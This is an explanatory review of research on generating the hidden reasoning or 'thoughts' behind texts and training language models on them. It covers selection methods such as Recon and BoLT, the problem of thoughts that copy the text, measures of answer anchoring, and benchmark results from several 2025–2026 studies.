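The 38.4% comes from a model that learned to write a thought and then a response from the conversation alone, with training that rewarded only the response. Nothing in the training required the response to depend on the thought, so the model could get better at imitating the speaker while its thoughts became less helpful to anyone else. Recon avoids this by having a model with fixed weights write the response, so training can improve the response only by improving the thought.

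Recon can also train a model to write better thoughts, using how closely the new remark matches the real one as the reward. Zhu and colleagues tried this only on the prime ministers. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, reached a win rate of 70.0% over single-pass thoughts, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 50.0%. In one example, the single-pass thought has the prime minister preparing a defence, while the trained model's thought has him planning to attack the opposition, which is closer to what he did. Gemini both supplied the reward and judged the results, and the check with GPT-5.6 Terra covered only the selection method, so the 70.0% may be inflated too.

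A thought might score well without explaining anything to others if it contains cues that only one model can use. In a test of this possibility, Qwen3-8B was given thoughts that GPT-5-mini had written and selected, and these still won 52.4% of the time. In the other direction, Qwen's selected thoughts gave GPT-5-mini no clear advantage.

The Supreme Court data covers Antonin Scalia and William Brennan. Recon's win rate was 61.3% when the past moments and thoughts came from the justice being predicted, but 49.0% when they came from the other justice. So the selected thoughts contain something specific to the person, not just general advice on how to sound like a judge.

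It is less clear what that something is. Style is one of the three things Gemini scores, so a thought might win by capturing how Scalia talks. It might also capture his views on the law. Those would be closer to reasoning, but a stable view is still different from what he was thinking before a particular question.

On the same Supreme Court data, single-pass thoughts seem to have added very little. Recon's thoughts won 62.7% of the time against a system with no thoughts, hardly more than the 61.3% they won against single-pass thoughts.

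### Thoughts that copy the text

The thought that best predicts a text is one that restates it. Suppose a thought about the bridge reads "I'll say that lorries may not use the bridge until further notice, that cars may cross one at a time, and that our engineers will inspect the pier again in August". With this in the prompt, any competent model will predict the notice with a perplexity close to 1, and a model asked to write the notice again will get nearly everything right. But the thought doesn't explain why the council wrote the notice.

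Wang and colleagues rely on instructions to prevent this. Their prompt for the first draft is written partly in the first person, as the model, and includes the statement "I will NOT copy the solution" twice in a row. The prompt also lets the model end its thought with an outline or a draft of the response. When the model rewrites a segment that serves as a draft, they instruct it to aim for something "neither too vague nor a direct copy".

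The instructions discourage thoughts that give away the response, but the score tends to favor them. If two versions of a segment both follow the instructions and one gives away slightly more of the response, that one will probably have the lower perplexity, and the search will keep it. This can happen at every step. The two filters that run afterwards check for repetition and endless hesitation, and neither compares the thought with the response.

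Zhu and colleagues also forbid copying in their prompt, and when they train a model with Recon, they add a penalty. A second judge checks whether the remark appears in the thought, counting minor paraphrases as copies, and any copy subtracts two points. A match earns at most one point, so copying always lowers the total score. They describe this penalty only for training, so when Recon selects among four thoughts, only the prompt instruction discourages copying.

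BoLT's formula partly protects against thoughts that copy the text. Such a thought gives the text a likelihood close to 1, but its prior is tiny, because a model that hasn't seen the text is about as unlikely to produce those exact words in a thought as in the text itself. The tiny prior cancels most of the gain. The other two methods have no prior in their scores. Ruan and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to concentrate on what the text leaves unstated, although TinyLlama learns this only by imitation.

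Other researchers treat a large fall in perplexity as a warning. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The rewriting model could succeed by simply putting the answer in the question. To prevent this, the researchers divide the perplexity of the correct answer before the rewrite by its perplexity afterwards, and apply a penalty if the ratio is above a threshold. In the earlier example, where perplexity fell from 10.0 to 8.2, the ratio is about 1.2. A thought that copied the response and reduced its perplexity to 1.1 would have a ratio of about 9.

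So the same fall in perplexity counts as success in one method and as cheating in another. A rewritten question shouldn't contain any of the answer, but a thought has to contain something about the text to lead to it. A threshold might remove the crudest copies from the perplexity search too, but it couldn't separate thoughts that explain half the text from thoughts that copy half of it.

A stricter control is to search the reasoning for the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how useful the opening part of a model's reasoning is to another model, and one version of its score gives no credit if that part already contains the answer. For mathematics, a program searches for the correct answer in phrases such as "the answer should be 104". For science and law-school questions, a language model does the searching. This works because each question has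 a single short answer. Reasoning can reveal a story in many ways, such as by giving its ending or the order of its scenes, so there is no single phrase to search for.

### One text, many thoughts

Even a thought that copies nothing from the text may not be what the author thought. The customer in the café may have ordered orange juice because they like it, because a doctor recommended it, because a friend ordered one first, or because the coffee machine was broken and juice was next on the menu. These explanations predict the order about equally well. Knowing that the coffee machine worked or that the customer came alone would rule some of them out, but a finished text seldom comes with enough context to leave only one.

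Worse, the true thought may be a poor predictor. Suppose the customer really was just thirsty and pointed at the first drink on the list. Then "I was feeling thirsty" is the whole truth, but Recon would choose "I like orange juice", which is false. People often act on reasons that don't fully determine what they do, and settle the rest by habit or at random. Choosing thoughts by how well they predict the text will tend to replace those reasons with more decisive ones. The prompt in the perplexity search adds to this bias by specifying that the response should feel like "the inevitable product of your thinking", even though most writers could have written something else.

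Suppose the engineer who wrote the bridge notice thought A, that the pier was cracked and the council had to restrict traffic, and then took the sentence about cars from an old notice. With BoLT's numbers, if the pool holds one A and one B, the method will wrongly assign B to the engineer six times in seven. With unlimited samples, it will do so three times in five, if we ignore all other thoughts.

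Drawing more samples can only bring the selected thoughts closer to the model's posterior, which depends on the model's own estimates of which thoughts are common and what text follows them. TinyLlama learned these estimates from web pages and from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini made up, and nothing in the process compares them with what any author thought.

Better estimates would help only up to a point. Suppose the model's odds were exactly right, so that of every five engineers who wrote this notice after thinking either A or B, two thought A and three thought B. A random draw at these odds would match a given engineer's thought 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), while always choosing B would match it 60% of the time. Nothing in x or y could improve on 60%, because the engineers wrote the same words in the same situation whichever thought they had.

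Repeating the loop may make matters worse. In the extreme case, every document is this notice, and each new model learns its prior from the thoughts selected in the previous round. B predicts the notice three times as well as A, so the odds of B against A triple each round, from 3 to 2 in the first to 9 to 2 in the second and 27 to 2 in the third. After a few rounds, thought A has almost vanished, even though two in five of the engineers had it. The drift should be much weaker in real collections, which are more varied and would include some notices that A predicts better than B. Still, Ruan and colleagues warn that a model trained repeatedly on its own thoughts may amplify particular biases.

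All of this assumes that the author's real thought is among the candidates. If none of them mentions Crick's worry about priority, no selection method can choose it.

The perplexity search has an odd version of this problem. For its classic books, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the opening paragraphs and invent a request the book might have answered. The model that writes the thought is then told to work out what the user wants, consider the "pain points" of the target reader, and plan an ending with a "Call to Action". These instructions suit a nineteenth-century novel poorly, because its author was not answering a user and probably did not plan a call to action. The search may find the best of these thoughts, but all the candidates follow the same template.

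Selection still removes some bad thoughts. "The bridge is perfectly safe" makes the notice very surprising, so any of the three methods would give it a low score. The result with the two justices also suggests that the surviving thoughts carry some information about the speaker. But selection leaves every thought that fits the text, and Zhu and colleagues write that success at reconstruction "does not establish that a selected trace recovers the user's true latent reasoning". Their data contains no record of what Scalia or Brennan was thinking, and to test against known reasoning they had to use a language model in place of a person.

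## What training experiments show

Researchers can't check generated thoughts against what a writer such as Scalia was actually thinking, but they can test whether training on those thoughts improves a model. The usual experiment trains one copy of a model on plain text and another on text with thoughts added, then gives both the same test. Choosing the plain text for a fair comparison is hard, because adding thoughts makes the text longer, and the thoughts often come from a more capable model and resemble the worked answers that score well on tests. Any of these differences could raise the second copy's score even if the thoughts explained nothing about the text.

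### Mathematics and general knowledge

Ruan and colleagues ran the experiment with the most comparisons. They trained copies of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and limited them to 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and 8 billion tokens of training in total. They trained one copy on the plain text, repeated up to 16 times. Two others trained on paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, one in ordinary styles and the other with detailed reasoning worked in. Another trained on the text and thoughts together, repeated about five times. The last copy was exempt from the 480-million-token limit and trained on 8 billion tokens of new mathematical text, which they expected to give an upper bound.

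| What TinyLlama read | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| New plain text | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated text | 22.4% | 20.2% | 33.3% |
| Thoughts paired with their text | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

(MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MMLU-STEM is its science and mathematics part.)

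Training on text paired with thoughts worked better than training on almost 17 times as much new text. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from keeping each thought with the text it explains, and not just from the quality of the thoughts. The GSM8K results fit this conclusion better than the MATH results do, because on GSM8K unpaired thoughts did slightly worse than paraphrases with reasoning.

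Ishibashi and colleagues used a larger student, Gemma2-9B, and less text, either 150,000 passages from American court opinions or 150,000 from scientific web pages. For each set, they trained one copy of the model on the plain text and another on the text with thoughts added. They tested every copy on all of MMLU, and GPT-4o sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty.

| What Gemma2-9B read | All questions | Science questions | Hardest questions |
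|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 65.8% | 64.0% | 41.3% |
| Plain legal text | 66.7% | 66.2% | 44.6% |
| Plain scientific text | 67.3% | 67.0% | 43.9% |
| Legal text with thoughts | 68.1% | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Scientific text with thoughts | 69.1% | 69.4% | 51.8% |

Adding thoughts to the training data raised scores by less than two points overall but by about eight on the hardest questions. On the easiest questions it made almost no difference, and the model trained on legal thoughts scored a point lower than the untrained one. The models trained on thoughts also lengthened their reasoning on harder questions much more than the models trained on plain text did, which may partly explain why the gains were larger there.

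Legal text with thoughts raised the science score by 4.3 points, more than plain scientific text did. Ishibashi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning skills transfer between fields. But plain court opinions raised the score by 2.2 points, so the thoughts account for only about half of the gain. Court opinions teach very little physics, so the thoughts probably added a general habit, such as recalling the relevant rule before choosing an answer.

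### Writing

A story has no correct answer, so experiments on writing need a judge. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 37,000 examples. About 20,000 were requests and responses with thoughts from their perplexity search, and the rest were public examples of reasoning in mathematics, programming and science. The result, DeepWriter-8B, averaged 71.8 out of 100 across the six categories of WritingBench, which covers professional and creative writing. GPT-4o averaged 75.7 and Claude 3.5 averaged 60.4. On LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, DeepWriter scored 91.3 and GPT-4o 83.1. (Both of these commercial models are now old.)

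Without the 20,000 writing examples, the WritingBench average fell to 62.7 and the LongBench-Write score to 82.9. That comparison removes the stories and essays along with the thoughts, so the scores may have fallen only because the model lost good writing to imitate. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same requests and responses without the thoughts, which would have separated the two effects.

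The test of the search is cleaner because it changes only the thoughts. With first-draft thoughts in place of the improved ones, the WritingBench average was 68.0 and the LongBench-Write score was 83.2. The search therefore added nearly four points on WritingBench and eight on LongBench-Write.

Language models gave all of these scores. Claude 3.7 judged WritingBench and LongBench-Write, and GPT-4o judged a third test, HelloBench. Claude 3.7 ranked its own writing first on both of its tests, but GPT-4o also ranked Claude 3.7 first, so it may just have been the best writer. A bigger worry is that these judges may score orderly, thorough text higher than human readers would, which would raise the scores of a model that plans before it writes.

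### Larger runs and a failure

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* describes a much larger experiment. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain web pages and the other on pages followed by thoughts. Because the thoughts took up much of the token budget, the second model was trained on only about a third as many pages. It still scored 50.1% on GSM8K, against 19.2% for the first model, and 21.8% on MATH, against 9.1%.

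The paper's main claim is that a model needs only a third of the training tokens to reach the same performance, a threefold gain in data efficiency. This counts only the new model's training tokens. Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics, generated about two-thirds of them, and the text it had been trained on is not counted. Generating the data also took about 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

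The researchers then simulated a shortage of text by limiting the web pages to 10 billion tokens and training for 40 billion tokens. The plain model was trained on its pages four times, and its scores levelled off or rose slowly. The model trained on both pages and thoughts saw them only once and kept improving.

Existing models also improved. Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.5% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, after training on 100 billion tokens of web pages with thoughts added and then on worked solutions. A copy trained only on the solutions scored 59.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 92.5% and 89.0%. But the comparison models weren't trained on the web pages at all, so some of the improvement could have come from the pages rather than the thoughts.

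Tan and colleagues filled this gap in 2026 by giving their comparison models the same amount of plain text, 10.5 billion tokens. Training on thoughts written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made Llama-3-8B much better but Qwen3-8B much worse.

| Further training | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MATH-500 | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.1% | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| Plain text | 15.6% | 8.2% | 82.2% | 62.1% |
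| Text with thoughts | 40.8% | 24.3% | 63.9% | 57.3% |

Tan and colleagues call the Qwen result surprising. Plain text also harmed Qwen, but the thoughts harmed it more on both of these tests. One likely reason is that Qwen had already learned to reason from better material, and 10.5 billion tokens of anything else partly overwrote what it had learned. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* also reports larger gains for Llama than for Qwen, and suggests that Llama's original training may have contained less reasoning. If so, thoughts may help today's leading models less, because they have had far more training in reasoning than Llama-3-8B.

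A short round of reinforcement learning restored most of the lost performance. Qwen now wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and gpt-oss-120b rewarded continuations that matched the original text. Scores recovered to 89.1% on GSM8K and 74.6% on MATH-500. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose to 42.5%, above the 38.8% measured before any of this training.

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains when it applied the perplexity search to 23 billion tokens of ordinary training text. The researchers added at most one explanatory note per thousand tokens, placing notes before sentences that were hard to predict but that a reader could infer from the preceding text. They trained one 680-million-parameter model on the original text and another on the expanded version. The second scored at most 2.07 percentage points higher on several tests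 of knowledge and reasoning. Almost none of the notes' wording came straight from the source, so verbatim copying doesn't explain the gain, although that check would not detect close paraphrases.

### Did the knowledge come from a stronger teacher?

When GPT-4o-mini writes explanations of web pages to train TinyLlama, the explanations can include mathematics that isn't on the pages. Any improvement in TinyLlama would then come mostly from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge rather than from the pages.

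The best control is to train on a different kind of text written by the same teacher. Ruan and colleagues did this with their paraphrases, and training on paired thoughts still scored 6 points higher on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any text by GPT-4o-mini would work as well. But the prompt for thoughts asks for missing background knowledge, so the thoughts may contain more information from GPT-4o-mini than a paraphrase does.

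Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, repeated the comparison on 200 million tokens of general web text, with a 300-million-parameter student and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the teacher. The teacher wrote either 32 paraphrases of each document or 32 thoughts to insert between its parts. They measured the student's average loss on ordinary web pages it had never seen, and estimated how much more real text a model trained only on real text would need to do as well.

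The answer was 1.48 times as much with paraphrases and 1.80 times with thoughts. But thoughts also make each document very long, so Kim and colleagues tried joining all the paraphrases of a document to the original. This reached 1.64 times without thoughts, so about half of the advantage of thoughts over separate paraphrases came from keeping related text together. The rest could reflect the teacher's knowledge, which they say worries them more for thoughts than for paraphrases.

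Ruan and colleagues' bootstrapping experiment comes close to removing the teacher, which would be a stricter test. GPT-4o-mini wrote only a small initial set of thoughts and TinyLlama wrote the rest, so any improvement from one round to the next can't be due to the teacher.

MATH scores rose through the third round and levelled off in the fourth. When the researchers also trained each model on MATH's own practice problems, the gains continued through the fourth round. The models outscored copies trained on plain text, whether those copies read the text the same number of times or about 3.4 times as often to match the total amount of training. In the version with new text each round, models did better when their thought-writer kept improving than when it stayed fixed, and the gap widened in later rounds.

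On GSM8K, by contrast, scores fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of the plain-text models. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made TinyLlama worse at understanding ordinary language, and it did become worse at predicting general web pages. After the models were trained on GSM8K's practice problems, their scores no longer fell across rounds and levelled off after the second.

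Two other results count against a simple teacher effect, but neither is decisive. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, thoughts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters made better training data than thoughts by a 7-billion-parameter model on six of eight tests, with one tie. But both writers had learned from the same much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Ishibashi and colleagues used a thought-writer of the same size as their student, Gemma2-9B-it. It had extra training in following instructions, though, and solved 81.2% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt. The best student trained on its thoughts reached 76.3%, up from 65.4%, so the student may have been catching up with its teacher. (Given five attempts at each problem, the student did better, at 91.7% to 85.0%.)

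### Did the models just read more?

In Ishibashi and colleagues' main comparison, the models with thoughts trained on about 2.3 times as many tokens as the others. When compared after the same number of tokens, the models with thoughts were still ahead in law and science. Ruan's experiments, Tan's experiments and the from-scratch experiments in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* matched the number of tokens from the start, so more training alone can't explain their gains.

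Matching the number of training tokens raises a different problem, because the model without thoughts needs other text in their place. If it trains on the same passages again, the experiment partly measures how little a model learns from repetition, which is a weakness of Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison. New text is a stronger baseline. Training with thoughts still gave better results than new text in Ruan's experiment and in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, where the model without thoughts was trained on three times as many pages.

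When new text has run out, the natural alternative to adding thoughts is adding paraphrases. Kim and colleagues compared the two, tuning the length of training separately for each to avoid training too much or too little. Thoughts gave better results with less added text, averaging 424 tokens against 708 for paraphrases. However, Kim and colleagues note that Ruan's group had earlier found no improvement in loss from thoughts on mathematical web text.

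### Did they get used to the test?

Llama-3-8B must be better at school mathematics than its 1.2% score suggests. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* reports that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.0% on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt. In Tan and colleagues' test, the untrained model probably failed to work through the problems and finish with answers that the marking program could read. Much of the rise to 40.8% may have come from learning to do that.

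The plain model in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* has a similar problem. It scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The test required written reasoning, and the marking program counted any answer it couldn't find as wrong.

Ishibashi and colleagues measured the effect of prompt format directly. Untrained Gemma2-9B solved 58.3% of GSM8K problems after five ordinary worked examples and 65.4% after a single example written as an inner monologue, a gain of seven points. Their MMLU prompts also used monologues, which may have favored the models trained on them. However, training on scientific thoughts raised the GSM8K score by about 11 points with either kind of prompt, so that gain doesn't depend on the monologue prompt.

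Ruan and colleagues' results depend more on format. At test time, their model normally reasons between the special markers that surrounded thoughts in training. When they made it reason in ordinary text instead, its MATH score fell from 25.4% to 20.3%, barely above the 19.4% for paraphrases with reasoning, and its MMLU-STEM score fell below that for paraphrases. The test is harsh because the model had learned to reason only between markers, but it shows that much of the advantage over paraphrases depends on prompting the model in the right way. However, when the researchers replaced their own worked examples with standard ones, the model trained on thoughts held up better than the one trained on paraphrases.

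Another way to deal with format is to teach it to every model being compared. Tan and colleagues gave their Llama models the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. The model previously trained on plain text reached 33.4% on GSM8K, and the one trained on thoughts reached 71.6%. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, the two models trained from scratch were then trained on the same 350,000 worked solutions. The plain-text model scored 33.8% on MATH-500, and the model with thoughts scored 82.4%. The models with thoughts may already have been more familiar with this style of reasoning, but they had clearly learned more than how to present an answer.

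Kim and colleagues avoid the problem, because predicting ordinary web pages requires no worked answer. The table shows which experiments include which controls.

| Experiment | Writer of the thoughts | Other text by the same writer | Equal training tokens | Control for test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, main experiment | GPT-4o-mini | Paraphrases | Yes | Two sets of worked examples |
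| Ishibashi and colleagues | Gemma2-9B-it | None | In one comparison | Two styles of prompt on GSM8K |
| *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, from scratch | Qwen3-8B | None | Yes | Same worked solutions for both models |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama | gpt-oss-120b | None | Yes | Same reinforcement learning for both models |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Paraphrases, separate and joined | Tuned separately | Loss on ordinary web pages |

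The experiments with the largest gains do not control for the teacher. In the two experiments that do, thoughts still outperform paraphrases, but by less than they outperform plain text in the headline comparisons.

### Why a score can't test fidelity

None of these experiments compares a generated thought with what the author was thinking. In the invented monologue about the bridge, the council decides against closing it because the hospital is 20 miles away. Even if the council never considered closing it, a model trained on the monologue would learn that closing a bridge can cut people off from a hospital, and it might answer questions about planning better as a result. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the monologue is accurate.

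Some of the gains can't depend on fidelity. The thoughts in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* are written as a reader's, not the author's. Ruan and colleagues' unpaired thoughts kept most of the gain on MATH, although a thought about one web page can't explain why someone else wrote another. Pairing helped more on GSM8K, but this doesn't establish fidelity, because a thought can fit its text without being the author's.

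Training one model on authors' recorded thoughts and another on generated thoughts wouldn't settle the matter either, because their scores would show only which kind of thought was more useful for training.

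## How seeing the finished text shapes the thought

Test scores show whether generated thoughts were useful for training. Researchers can also measure how much the finished text determined those thoughts, which matters because a model trained on them will have to reason without seeing the text.

In the earlier example, the answer is 890, the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A model that can see this answer might begin "Let's try n = 890", do the division and confirm that it works. Every step is correct, and so is the final answer. But a student that learns to begin this way is stuck on a new problem, because it has no number to try. It needed to learn the step that shows n + 10 must divide 900.

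The thought is generated from P(z | x, y), but the student has to generate it from P(z | x). Peng and colleagues call this difference a train-inference mismatch. They expect it to do the most harm on unfamiliar problems, where the student can't rely on patterns from its training examples.

### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues measure the gap in three ways.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of y's distinctive words that appear in z. It excludes common words such as "the" and any word already in x, and it gives rarer words more weight. For the bridge notice, "bridge" and "pier" don't count because the context mentions both. If the remaining words are "lorries", "cars", "engineers" and "August", all equally rare, a thought that uses two of them scores 0.5.

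*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much y helps to predict the thought as the model writes it. It relies on entropy, H, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are. A choice among four equally likely tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, and a choice between two has an entropy of 1 bit. At each point in the thought, the researchers compare the entropy of the next token without y and with it:

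A_traj = average of [H(next token | x, z so far) − H(next token | x, y, z so far)]

If seeing the notice typically narrows four likely tokens to two, the score is 1 bit. The score is an average over only five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the thought, to save computing.

*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and measures how much the thought helps to predict y. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of y's tokens, in bits. It is always negative, and −ℓ is the *surprisal*, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The score is the share of y's surprisal that the thought removes:

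A_prob = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x)

If ℓ is −2.0 bits per token without the thought and −1.2 with it, the thought removes 0.8 of the 2.0 bits, so the score is 0.4. A thought that copies y scores close to 1, and one that makes y harder to predict scores 0.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to give the answer away, as several of the prompts described earlier do. Peng and colleagues tested this on requests that people had sent to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. Qwen3-Max wrote the finished responses and improved them over several rounds, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote the thoughts behind them.

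The neutral prompt asked for a solution followed by the reasoning that led to it. The suppression prompt added a command, repeated three times, not to "output or hint at" the solution in the reasoning. A harsher version threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

With the plain suppression prompt, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, as did probabilistic anchoring, from 52.3 to 50.6, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. So the model used fewer of the response's words, but the response better predicted what the model would write next.

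Peng and colleagues rescaled each measure so that 0 is the average for thoughts written without seeing y and 50 is the median of the four methods they compared, so these scores are not percentages. In the original units, the fall in entropy grew by about a tenth, from 0.315 to 0.347 per token. The rescaling matters even more for probabilistic anchoring, where a score of 52.3 means that the average thought removed only 5.8% of the response's surprisal.

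Peng and colleagues explain the rise by comparing it to what psychologists call an ironic process. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, and one theory is that they have to keep checking for the thought they want to avoid. A model that must not reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of the answer to avoid it, so that the answer influences every word.

Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation. In an appendix, they call it a hypothesis and list three tests for future work, such as checking whether the model attends more to y when told to hide it. The rise is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. Two other suppression prompts produced slightly less anchoring than the neutral prompt. An earlier version of the research used a different measure, and the rise it found with the plain suppression prompt disappeared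 after recalibration.

The way trajectory anchoring is measured could also explain this result. The score compares predictions made with y to predictions made from only x and the thought so far. Once the thought reveals the response, both sets of predictions can use that information, so seeing y adds little. If the thought keeps the response hidden, the gap between the predictions stays wide. Successfully hiding the response would therefore raise the score even if the model did no monitoring. Consistent with this, across the neutral prompt and all four suppression prompts, trajectory anchoring was higher when the finished thought revealed less about the response.

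Other studies disagree about what happens when a language model is told not to mention something. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave models instructions of the form "do not mention X" and found that X became more accessible immediately afterwards. The effect grew when long or related text followed the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept much more readily than one the prompt never mentioned, but generally no more readily than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it.

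In Peng's experiment, suppression should be compared with open mention, because the neutral prompt also leaves the response in view. Overall attention to the concept was slightly lower under suppression than under open mention, although a few of the model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) showed the opposite. Telling a model to hide an answer therefore doesn't remove the answer's influence, but the evidence that it strengthens that influence is weak.

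### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose giving the model a *skeleton* to follow instead. The model writes this numbered list of abstract steps before it writes the thought. Each step has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of what to do, without the result. For example, a step can say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph for each step.

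A skeleton for the bridge notice might look like this (an illustration, not output from the study):

> 1. Plan: decide what residents need to know.
> 2. Infer: work out how the damage affects the load the pier can carry.
> 3. Branch: compare full closure with restricting some traffic.
> 4. Evaluate: check when an inspection would be practical.
> 5. Summarise: put the restrictions before the timetable.

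Even this skeleton reveals something about the response, since step 4 is there only because the notice mentions an inspection. Peng and colleagues calculate that the labels in a ten-step skeleton leak at most 30 bits, because each label is one of eight and so carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The descriptions and the number of steps can leak more.

That limit covers only what passes through the skeleton. The model still has y in its prompt when it writes the paragraphs, so it can also use y directly. The final thoughts contained far more of the response's distinctive words than the skeletons did, with lexical anchoring of 11.4% against 4.7% before rescaling. A stricter design would remove y before the second stage, but Peng and colleagues didn't test one.

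Skeletons still lowered all three scores. The table's last column gives the share of thoughts that scored below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
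| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Peng and colleagues call the low-scoring region "Reason" and describe the thoughts in it as authentic reasoning. The scores can't fully support that name, because the cut-off of 50 comes from the methods under comparison, and a thought that depends little on y may still not be good reasoning.

In another check, which gave a less impressive result, the researchers kept each request, swapped in a different response and had the model write the thought again. A thought that depends less on the response should change less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of neutral thoughts changed by 0.812 and that of skeleton thoughts by 0.799, so the skeleton made very little difference. Some of this change would occur between any two attempts.

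Two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated 500 thoughts on a five-point scale. They first judged, without seeing the response, whether each thought stood on its own as a derivation. The skeleton raised Claude's average rating from 4.38 to 4.62 and GPT's from 3.58 to 4.11. The judges then saw the response and rated how much it seemed to drive the thought. The skeleton helped less on this measure, lowering Claude's average from 3.56 to 3.45 and GPT's from 4.48 to 4.16.

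A second version of the method produced a larger fall, to 2.70 and 3.04. Models often left out labels or put results in the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues trained a large model to write skeletons and the thoughts that follow from them.

### What students lose

For the training experiments, Peng and colleagues used 100,000 LMArena requests, with thoughts written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the results for one student, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests models on open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests them on conversations of several turns, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

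| Thoughts used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, by the trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

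Hiding the answer helped a little on single requests but hurt in longer conversations, while skeletons helped on every test. The order of work seems to matter most. When the trained writer mixed the skeleton into the reasoning instead of finishing it first, the student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 it scored with the neutral prompt.

The last column shows that ordinary answer-visible training cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score by more than half, and the best remedy recovered less than a third of the loss. Peng and colleagues suggest that these thoughts "actively teach harmful reasoning patterns", but they point out that the training data contained little mathematics comparable to AIME's. Training on 100,000 chatbot requests might have damaged the student's mathematics even if every thought had come from forward reasoning, and they don't report an AIME score for a student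 trained that way. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 33.3 and 40.0 is two problems.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares thoughts written with and without seeing the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote two thoughts for each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one after also being shown the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only thoughts that ended in the right answer, and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

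Training on the forward thoughts barely changed the score on MATH-500, from 95.2% to 95.1%, but training on the answer-visible thoughts lowered it to 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the student trained on forward thoughts scored 71.7%, and the one trained on answer-visible thoughts scored 44.4%. Both had read about the same problems, so a shortage of mathematics can't explain the difference. Length doesn't explain it either, because forward thoughts cut to match the shorter answer-visible ones still gave 95.0% on MATH-500.

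Most of the harm came from the request rather than from seeing the answer. With the answer still in the prompt, an instruction to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end gave 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. This is a problem for generating thoughts about finished text, because the prompt usually has to ask for reasoning that leads to the text. It also complicates Peng's conclusion about suppression, since telling the model to hold the answer back until the end did help here.

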